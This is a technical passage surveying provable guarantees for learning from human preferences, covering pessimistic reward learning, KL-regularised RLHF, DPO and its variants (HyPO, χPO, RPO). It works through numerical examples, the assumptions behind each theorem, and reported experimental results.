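| Response | Best fit, relative to B | Worst case, relative to B | Truth, relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.99 | +0.56 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +3 | −1.9 | −2 |

The slack lets A's reward fall by only 0.43, because 100 labels are evidence against lowering it. Only one label supports C, so the same slack lets C's reward fall by 4.9. If the learner must choose a single response, it picks A.

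FREEHAND also evaluates mixtures of responses. Choosing A with probability 96% and C with probability 4% raises the worst case from 0.56 to about 0.60. The two responses share one slack, so a reward function that uses all of it to make A as bad as possible must leave C at +3. The mixture's true reward is about 0.12 lower than that of always choosing A.

Without the reference value, B and C would tie because each has a worst-case reward of 0, the lowest value allowed. They would tie even though C's reward is 1.9 below B's under some reward functions in the set.

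The result depends on the slack $\zeta$. With $\zeta$ below about 0.3, the pessimistic learner would also pick C. The true reward function needs a slack of 2.08 to be in the confidence set, so at $\zeta=2$ it falls just outside and the proof does not cover this choice, even though it is the right one. The theorem sets $\zeta$ to an unspecified constant times $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$, so a practitioner has to find a workable value by trial.

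A is the safer choice because the data cover it better. With pairs drawn at random in the same proportions, the ratio $C_{\text{tr}}$ would be 1.01 for the policy that always answers A and 101 for the policy that always answers C. By that measure, competing with C could take 100 times as many comparisons as competing with A.

### What the proofs assume

- The pairs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Splitting rankings into pairs breaks this assumption, and so does choosing new prompts in the light of earlier labels. The error bound of Zhu and colleagues is more lenient, because it takes the compared pairs as given and requires independence only of the labels.

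- The labels follow Bradley-Terry with a single hidden reward. Zhan and colleagues allow other increasing link functions, but the learner must know which one applies. Cyclic preferences violate the assumption under any of them.

- The true reward belongs to the class that the learner fits (realisability). Latham and Moharrami warn that training a linear layer on top of a frozen network does not establish this, and that the error from a wrong class need not vanish with more data. They add that the maximum-likelihood bound does not automatically apply to reward models whose features change during training, which includes InstructGPT's.

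- Rewards are bounded, and the learner knows the bound. A generous bound is safe but expensive, since it enters $\kappa$ exponentially.

- The learner solves the max-min problem exactly. Zhan and colleagues concede that this step is computationally hard in general, and they outline a gradient-based substitute to which Theorem 1 does not apply.

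## Proofs for KL-regularised training and direct methods

Developers usually train language models on preferences by fitting a reward model and optimising the policy against it with a KL penalty, or by using DPO, which skips the reward model. Unlike FREEHAND, neither method searches for the worst reward consistent with the labels, so the theorems for pessimistic algorithms do not cover them.

An identity in the work of Xiong and colleagues shows what a guarantee for these methods has to control. Let $\hat r$ be a fitted reward, $\hat\pi$ the KL-regularised optimum for that reward, and $\pi$ any policy to compare it with. If $J$ is the KL-regularised objective under the true reward $r^*$, then

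$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The first term is the amount by which the fitted reward underrates $\pi$, which is small if the data cover $\pi$ well. The second is the amount by which it overrates the trained policy, which is harder to bound because training favours overrated responses. The last term can only reduce the loss.

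In the three-response example, maximum likelihood estimates the reward of A as 0.99 higher than that of B, and the reward of C as 3 higher than that of B. With $\beta=1$, the KL-regularised optimum under these estimates raises the probability of C from 10% to about 53%, whereas under the true reward that probability would fall below 1%. Training therefore lowers the average true reward from 2.30 for the reference policy to 1.29. Raising $\beta$ to 5 limits the probability of C to 15%, but even a perfect reward model would then raise the probability of A only from 50% to 57%.

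### Adding pessimism to the KL objective

Xiong and colleagues keep the linear reward and the Bradley-Terry labels of Zhu and colleagues and add the KL penalty to the objective. Their offline algorithm has two versions, both built on the uncertainty

$$\Gamma(x,y)=b\,\|\phi(x,y)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i z_iz_i^\top,$$

where $v$ is again a reference point and $b$ is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2+\lambda B^2}$. The matrix $\Sigma$ is a sum over the compared pairs, so it grows with the data, and $\Gamma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in the directions that annotators keep testing.

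One version subtracts $\Gamma(x,y)$ from the score of each response, then optimises as usual. If $b$ is large enough, the reduced reward is below the true one everywhere (relative to the reference point), so the second term of the identity is at most zero, and the learned policy is at most $2\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[\Gamma(x,y)]$ worse than any policy $\pi$ in the class. The other version penalises the average features of the whole policy. Its bound is tighter, and if $v$ is the average feature vector of an existing policy, the learned policy is at least as good as that one, however poor the data are. But the first version is much easier to use with PPO, which needs a score for each response.

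It also leads to a pessimistic form of DPO. The optimum for the reduced reward satisfies $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\Gamma(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the loss

$$-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}+\Gamma(x_i,y_i^w)-\Gamma(x_i,y_i^l)\Big).$$

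When the winner is the less certain of the two responses, the added margin is positive, so the policy can fit the label with a smaller increase in the winner's probability.

Suppose each response in the example has its own feature and B is the reference point. The uncertainty is then $b/\sqrt{100}$ for A and $b$ for C. The fitted reward overrates C by 5 relative to B, so $b=5$ just covers the error. The reduced rewards are 0.49 for A and −2 for C, and with $\beta=1$ the optimal policy gives A 66% and C about 1%. The theorem's constants suggest a value of $b$ in the tens for this reward range. With $b=30$, the penalty on A is 3, which is more than its lead over B, and the policy gives B 86%. The policy's average reward of 2.14 is below the reference policy's. A developer would have to tune $b$ by experiment, as with FREEHAND's slack.

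### Collecting new labels

A learner that can still ask for labels can also control the second term by having annotators judge the trained policy's responses. Each round of Xiong and colleagues' online algorithm first fits the reward to all labels so far and computes the KL-regularised optimum, without pessimism. The resulting policy generates one response in each new pair, and a second policy, the "enhancer", generates the other. The enhancer picks the responses whose reward relative to the first policy is most uncertain, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from that policy.

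When rewards are linear in $d$ features, the algorithm does not need offline data with good coverage. After roughly $d\log d$ rounds and about $d^2/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors, at least one round has produced a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. The developer has to use a validation set to find that policy. With 1,000 features, the algorithm needs thousands of rounds of labelling. A hybrid version starts from an existing dataset and uses the reference policy as the second sampler. It is simpler, but its guarantee requires the existing data to cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy reasonably well.

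Xiong and colleagues tested the hybrid version on a 3-billion-parameter model, using prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness comparisons. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, stood in for human annotators and also scored the results. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 labelled pairs. The hybrid method used the same number of labels, but 52,000 of them were for new responses generated over three rounds.

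They also tested two methods that generate new responses without new human labels. RSO (rejection sampling optimisation) fits a reward model to the dataset, uses rejection sampling to draw responses from the KL-regularised optimum, labels them with the reward model and runs DPO on the result. If the best response scores 1 higher than a typical one and $\beta=0.1$, rejection sampling accepts only about one sample in 22,000. Multi-step RSO raises this rate by approaching the optimum through a series of policies with gradually smaller $\beta$. With 11 steps, it accepts about 40% of samples at each step.

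| Method | Labels for fresh responses | Score on test prompts | Score on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| DPO | none | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | from the fitted reward model | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | from the fitted reward model | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid | from UltraRM-13B | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Multi-step RSO gained 0.44 over DPO without any new labels from the stand-in annotator, compared with 0.52 for the hybrid method. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it preferred the hybrid model to DPO on 42, preferred DPO on 13, and judged 45 to be ties. Multi-step RSO beat DPO by 37 to 24, a difference that could be chance. None of these runs used the pessimistic penalty or the uncertainty-seeking enhancer, so they support using fresh responses but do not test the paper's main offline theorem.

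In a larger experiment, three rounds of online training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Preview to 30.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark of 805 prompts. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers lowered the win rate to 24.2%, still well ahead of offline DPO.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and RLHF can behave very differently when the data cover only some of the responses, even though the standard derivation of DPO makes them look equivalent.

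The example shows the reason. Remove the one comparison that involves C. DPO's loss then depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{0.5}{0.4}\,e^{0.99}\approx3.4.$$

A policy that gives A 77%, B 23% and C no probability satisfies this, and so does one that gives A 7.7%, B 2.3% and C 90%. Their losses are identical, but their average true rewards are 2.77 and 0.28. In RLHF, the reward model also has no data on C, so it could give C any score in the allowed range. But if rewards must lie between 0 and 3, the KL-regularised optimum cannot give C more than 53%. Putting the comparison back makes the problem worse for DPO. C won its only comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the probability of C approaches 1, unless something caps the implicit reward.

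The theorem of Song and colleagues covers the case where the reference policy never produces some response. They assume that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. A policy whose implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on every response the reference policy produces meets this condition, but its probabilities for those responses are too small by a factor of $e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$. The missing probability can go to the response with reference probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the objective $-\infty$. With $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.1$, the missing probability is 10% for $\beta=1$ and 63% for $\beta=0.1$.

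This proves that an accurate implicit reward is not enough, but it does not prove that gradient descent starting from the reference model would find such a policy. The infinite loss is also partly an artefact, since a language model gives every sequence of tokens positive probability. If the reference probability of the missing response were $e^{-100}$ instead of zero, a policy that gave that response 10% probability would add about 10 to the divergence.

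Song and colleagues then give upper bounds for both methods.

| | DPO | RLHF with exact optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage condition | $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy $\pi$ | the same ratio is at most $C_{\text{loc}}$ for every policy with KL divergence at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference |
| Further assumption | none | the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$ |
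| Loss in $J$ | of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$ | of order $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

The proofs bound the reward error on the trained policy's responses by the error on the reference policy's responses multiplied by the coverage ratio. In RLHF, the trained policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the regularised objective. Its fitted reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most $2R'$, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$.

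For language models, the local condition is little easier to meet than the global one. The least likely of the roughly $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses has a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$. If $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF must stay within a KL divergence of 20 from the reference model. A policy that follows the reference model 98.2% of the time and gives that one response the other 1.8% has a divergence of about 19, but its coverage ratio is about $10^{468}$. Exact RLHF has a tighter limit because rewards are bounded, so the optimum cannot multiply any response's reference probability by more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$, or 485 million. This limit applies to every response but is too large for a useful guarantee. Song and colleagues note that a bounded KL divergence can allow exponentially large ratios, and they assume that $C_{\text{loc}}$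 is reasonably small.

### Regularising DPO on fresh samples

DPO applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues therefore propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises DPO's loss plus $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At each step, HyPO estimates the divergence from responses sampled from the current policy. These samples need no labels, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network.

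In the example without C, a small penalty of this kind determines C's probability, which DPO leaves unspecified. Among all the policies with the right ratio of A to B, the one closest to the reference policy gives C a probability of about 11%. HyPO would therefore leave C's probability roughly unchanged, which is sensible for a response that nobody has judged.

Song and colleagues compared DPO and HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

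| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Song and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, and the differences in win rate are larger than the variation between seeds. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for chat, updating only the last four layers, HyPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 30.7%, and DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On summarisation, however, HyPO had a lower win rate than PPO. They suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better, which their coverage theory does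 not explain.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Pessimistic algorithms compete with any policy that the data cover, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Song and colleagues conjecture that KL-regularised RLHF cannot do this. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to how the KL divergence measures distance, and they change the penalty.

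Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in 100 million samples. The ratio of the two probabilities is a million, and the data almost certainly contain no comparison that involves this response. Yet the KL divergence is only about 0.13, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The $\chi^2$-divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\Big],$$

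depends on the ratio itself, and is about 5,000.

The $\chi^2$-divergence suits the problem because it controls how far the reward error can grow. If the fitted reward has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on pairs from the reference policy, its average error on responses from another policy is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D}$, where $D$ is the $\chi^2$-divergence of that policy. With a penalty of $\beta D$, the learner can gain from overrated responses at most about

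$$\varepsilon\sqrt D-\beta D\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

plus a term of order $\varepsilon$, no matter how far the policy moves. The penalty therefore acts as pessimism without a confidence set. No such bound holds for the KL divergence, which can stay small while $D$ becomes enormous.

DPO's derivation needs a formula that expresses the reward through the optimal policy. A pure $\chi^2$ penalty does not supply one, because its optimum can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two divergences together. The optimum then satisfies

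$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\varphi\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)+Z(x),\qquad \varphi(z)=z+\log z,$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels as before. Their method, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), is DPO with $\varphi$ in place of the logarithm. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to twice the reward range.

Under $\chi$PO, once a response's probability exceeds its reference probability, it grows roughly linearly with reward, instead of exponentially as under KL regularisation. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the $\chi$PO optimum can multiply a response's reference probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, while the KL-regularised optimum can multiply it by up to $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

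The following figures are for the three-response example with $\beta=1$.

| Penalty | Reward used in training | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | true | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 2.75 |
| KL | fitted | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| $\chi^2$ + KL | true | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| $\chi^2$ + KL | fitted | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.07 |

The combined penalty loses 0.13 when the fitted reward is right and gains 0.78 when it is wrong. Most of this effect comes from stronger regularisation. A KL penalty with $\beta=2.45$ also keeps the probability of C at 23% under the fitted reward, but reaches only 2.55 with the true reward. The combined penalty's advantage is small because the two penalties differ most for rare responses, and C has a reference probability of 10%.

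Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses. A safe response has reward 0.5 and reference probability 0.5. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. A common response with reward 0 has the remaining probability. With $n$ comparisons, the chance that neither rare response appears is about 13%, and the fitted model may then swap their rewards. For $n=100$ and $\beta=0.1$, this mistake leads DPO to give the bad rare response 60% probability, and its expected reward is 0.30 below that of the safe response. With $\chi$PO, the bad response gets 3% and the loss is 0.03.

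They conclude that no choice of $\beta$ works well for DPO, but this is too strong for this case. With $\beta=1/\log n$, about 0.22 here, DPO loses only 0.08, and this loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows. They refer to a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every $\beta$.

### The guarantee for χPO

The main theorem measures plain reward, without a penalty. With a suitable $\beta$ and with high probability, $\chi$PO loses at most a constant times

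$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

relative to a comparison policy $\pi$. $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The coefficient $C^\pi$ depends only on the comparison policy. In the example it is 2 for the policy that always answers A and 10 for the one that always answers C.

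The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels on pairs drawn from the reference policy and a policy class that contains the optimum for the combined penalty. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^\pi$, which the developer does not know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ works for all comparison policies at once, but the bound then contains $C^\pi$ instead of its square root. The bound also still depends exponentially on the reward range.

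Like the trajectory ratio of Zhan and colleagues, $C^\pi$ can grow exponentially with the length of the response. If a policy always gives the same 100-token answer and the reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, $C^\pi$ is about 38,000. Some earlier algorithms use coefficients that reflect how a reward learned on some responses carries over to others, but Huang and colleagues write that this does not seem possible with their technique. Their experiments compare $\chi$PO with DPO on only one task, TL;DR, so the proof is the main support for the method.

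Huang and colleagues also examine a popular fix for DPO, which adds a supervised loss on samples from the reference policy. Earlier proofs gave this method a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Those proofs assume that the policy class contains the average of any two of its policies, which is not true of language models with a fixed architecture. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without this assumption.

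$\chi$PO's guarantee relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences are unrestricted and the goal is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. A self-play version of $\chi$PO reaches that goal under a stronger coverage condition.

### When greedy training is enough

As in Zhu's case, the problematic responses in Huang's example become a smaller share of the data as the dataset grows. If the problem stays fixed and the pairs come from the reference policy, training without pessimism does much better. In the example, 101 pairs drawn that way would include about 18 that compare C with A or B, so a chance win for C would have little effect.

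*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* attributes to Wu and colleagues (2025) a proof that the regularised loss then falls like $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the pessimistic algorithms. The closed-form optimum explains this rate. If $\pi^*$ is the KL-regularised optimum for the true reward, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\operatorname{Var}_{\pi^*}(\hat r-r^*)$$

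for small errors. The reward error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the loss depends on its square.

*Demystifying* goes further by evaluating only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The expected loss of that response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons $n$, like $e^{-cn}$, so the number needed for a loss of $\epsilon$ grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The main assumption is that, under every reward function in the class, the best response to a prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin. Once the fitted reward is close enough to the true one, both therefore rank the same response highest, and the remaining error causes no loss.

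The margin assumption is hard to accept for text, because the best answer to a prompt usually has a paraphrase that is almost as good. This makes the margin tiny, and the constant $c$ shrinks with it. The proof also relies on bounded rewards to ensure the reference policy covers the trained one. If rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the ratio between the two policies can again be as large as 485 million. The result shows that greedy methods can learn quickly on a fixed problem with enough data, but not that current preference datasets are large enough.

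Generalisation may be a better explanation for text, because a model can learn about responses that never appear in the data. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with linear rewards and policies. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, the reward equals the feature, and the reference policy chooses each response a third of the time. Even if annotators compare only the first two, their labels can be used to estimate the feature's weight. With $\beta=1$ and enough labels, DPO then moves the three probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The best response becomes more likely although annotators never compared it, and both responses in the data become less likely.

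Developers often see DPO lower the probability of both winning and losing responses. The effect is harmless in this example, but it would be harmful if the feature were length and the longest response were padded and useless, because DPO would still give that response a probability of 67%. The effect is also harmful in Huang and colleagues' four-response example, where DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data and raises that of the bad rare response.

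### When the models cannot represent the optimum

All of these theorems assume realisability. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) ask which method performs better without this assumption. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the only errors come from limits on what the networks can represent.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
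|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| Policy model cannot | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | either can win |

Limits on what the policy model can represent matter more for DPO than for RLHF, because DPO fits preference probabilities, and the policy that fits them best need not have the highest value. Suppose that in the three-response example the policy can change how often it answers A, but must keep B four times as likely as C. With the true reward and $\beta=1$, the RLHF policy answers A 80.2% of the time. DPO has only one adjustable number to fit both A's 73% win rate against B and its 95% win rate against C, and the resulting policy answers A 77.5% of the time. The DPO policy's value is only about 0.002 lower. Shi and colleagues prove that a gap exists in some problems, but not that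 it is large in typical ones.

They also show that training DPO on freshly labelled pairs does not always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss resemble the RLHF objective. If the reward and policy classes are equivalent, but cannot represent the true reward or the optimal policy, RLHF and offline DPO give the same result, and DPO with freshly labelled pairs can beat both.

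Which case applies to language models is not obvious. In InstructGPT, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy 175 billion, which suggests that the reward model was the weak point. But the policy has a harder function to learn. A reward model only has to score a finished response. To choose the first word well, the policy must take into account how good the continuations of that word are likely to be. For a token that does not end the response, the quantity it has to represent is

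$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\exp\Big(\frac{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $s$ is the next token, and $q^*$ equals the reward when the response ends. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. Xiong and colleagues make a related point about data, since the number of comparisons in their bounds depends on the complexity of the reward model and not on that of the language model.

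Shi and colleagues formalise this as a theorem about sample size for two-token responses. The first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and the learner already knows the weights for the second token's reward. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$. The best policy depends on all $d$ features, and DPO's error cannot fall below order $d/n$.

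The practical advantage is uncertain. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for a good reward model. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 3 before constants. Achieving the smaller error also requires searching over subsets of features. Their bound for an estimator that is feasible to compute is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower bound applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ is larger than $d/n$, so the theorem does not prove that the feasible estimator beats DPO.

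Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a dataset of safety comparisons. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy and an accurate reward, and DPO with fresh samples did better when only the reward model was weak. But in the runs with an accurate reward, they gave RLHF the true reward model, so those runs do not show how well it would have learned one from comparisons. In a separate test of learning from labels, an explicit reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as they cut the data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000.

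## How provable algorithms are approximated in practice

FREEHAND's last step uses the reward function that makes a policy look worst, among all those that fit the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. For linear rewards, this function has a closed form. For a neural reward model, finding it means retraining the network while limiting how much worse it fits the labels. Because the answer changes with the policy, training a policy for 10,000 steps would require 10,000 such runs. Since 2023, several groups have proposed objectives that keep some of this pessimism and need only ordinary stochastic gradients.

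### FREEHAND as gradient ascent and descent

In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues replace the limit on the fit with a price. Their relaxed problem is

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big\{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]-\omega\sum_{i=1}^n\log P_r(o_i\mid\tau_i^0,\tau_i^1)\Big\}.$$

The weight $\omega>0$ is a Lagrange multiplier. (Zhan and colleagues write it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) A reward function can still assign the policy a low value, but it incurs a penalty of $\omega$ for each unit of log-likelihood it loses. A larger $\omega$ keeps the worst-case reward function closer to the maximum-likelihood fit and so allows less pessimism.

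Both players are neural networks, a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a reward model with parameters $\psi$. Each training step moves $\theta$ uphill and $\psi$ downhill. For the policy, the learner samples a trajectory $\tau$ from $\pi_\theta$ and uses REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient estimate:

$$\hat g_\theta=r_\psi(\tau)\sum_h\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h).$$

This formula appears in the appendix without the logarithm. Implemented as printed, it would make the update for an action with 1% probability a hundred times too small.

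For the reward model, the learner samples a trajectory $\tau'$ from the current policy, another trajectory $\tau''$ from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and one comparison $i$ from the dataset. The estimate is

$$\hat g_\psi=\nabla_\psi r_\psi(\tau')-\nabla_\psi r_\psi(\tau'')-\omega\,n\,\nabla_\psi\log P_{r_\psi}(o_i\mid\tau_i^0,\tau_i^1).$$

Descending along this gradient lowers the score of the policy's current responses, raises the score of reference responses, and improves the fit to one label. The appendix omits the factor $n$, which is needed because one randomly drawn comparison stands in for a sum over $n$ comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, omitting it makes the labels count 10,000 times less than they do in the objective. A developer who tunes the weight by trial and error would compensate for the missing factor without noticing.

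### What the relaxed version loses

FREEHAND's guarantee covers the exact solution of the original problem, but alternating gradient steps may not find even the solution of the relaxed one. For example, if $x$ is chosen to maximise $xy$ and $y$ to minimise it, the solution is $x=y=0$, but simultaneous steps of size 0.1 spiral away from it, and the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Expected reward has the same structure because it is a sum of probabilities multiplied by scores. The likelihood term adds curvature that damps the spiral, but only for score differences that the comparisons test. Zhan and colleagues do not prove convergence for neural networks.

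The weight $\omega$ also replaces the slack $\zeta$, which the theorem at least specifies up to a constant. In the three-response example, $\omega\approx0.11$ reproduces the policy that FREEHAND finds with a slack of 2, which answers A 96% of the time and C 4%. The exact solution answers C 28% of the time at $\omega=1$ and 54% of the time at $\omega=2$. The useful range of $\omega$ is therefore narrow, and its location cannot be determined from the labels.

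Each step needs fresh responses from the policy, so the method is offline only in the sense that the human labels are fixed. The policy and reward model must also both be in memory with their optimiser states, whereas PPO keeps its reward model frozen. Zhan and colleagues expect the method to work because Rigter and colleagues obtained good results in 2022 with a similar relaxation on D4RL, a standard collection of offline control tasks. In that earlier work, the learner observes rewards and the adversary alters a learned model of the environment. Zhan and colleagues report no experiments to test whether the result carries over to an adversarial reward model.

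### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from nearly the same objective and remove the adversary by algebra. They add a KL penalty and write

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big\{\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

where $y$ comes from $\pi$, $y_0$ comes from a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\mathcal L$ is the summed logistic loss of the reward model. Apart from the KL penalty, this is the relaxed FREEHAND objective with $\alpha=1/\omega$. (Liu and colleagues average the loss over the data, so their weight is $\eta=\alpha/n$.) The derivation then has four steps.

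1. Exchange the order, so that the minimum over rewards is outside and the maximum over policies inside.
2. Solve the inner problem. Its solution is the usual KL-regularised optimum $\pi_r$, and its value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, averaged over prompts.
3. Substitute $r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z_r$. The baseline's reward enters with a minus sign, so the two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel and leave $-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big]$.
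4. Put a trainable policy in place of $\pi_r$ and drop the constant.

The result is regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)-\alpha\beta\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Developers had already been adding such a term to DPO as a practical fix, and the derivation shows that it is what remains of the adversarial reward.

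The KL penalty is essential here. Without it, the worst-case reward in the three-response example gives A and C the same score, so every mixture of the two is optimal for that reward, but only one mixture solves the max-min problem. The penalty gives each reward a single best policy, and Liu and colleagues prove that the policy obtained after the exchange also solves the original problem.

Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. In the example with $\beta=1$, DPO alone pushes the probability of C towards 1. The supervised term lowers it to 20% with $\alpha=1$, to 6% with $\alpha=10$, and to 2% with $\alpha=100$. At $\alpha=100$, the policy nearly matches the distribution of preferred responses, in which C makes up one in 101.

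The choice of baseline matters most for responses that nobody compared. Without the comparison involving C, a baseline of winners drives C's probability to zero, while a baseline of samples from the reference policy leaves it at its original 10%.

### What RPO's proof assumes and what its tests found

The exchange in step 1 requires a compact reward class and a "convex-like" objective. This means that for any two reward functions and any weights, some third function in the class must do at least as well as the weighted average of their objectives, for every policy at once. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because a third network may be unable to produce the average of two networks' outputs. Huang and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier proofs for the supervised term. The theorem also differs from practice in allowing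 every policy that stays within the reference policy's support.

The guarantee has the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate and requires coverage only of the comparison policy, but it is looser than FREEHAND's because it contains the square of the concentrability coefficient and a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$ for rewards between 0 and $R$. For a loss of at most 0.1 with $R=3$, a coefficient of 1 and a logarithmic term of 10, it requires about 300 million comparisons, ignoring its small KL term. FREEHAND's bound gives 490,000 comparisons times an unspecified constant.

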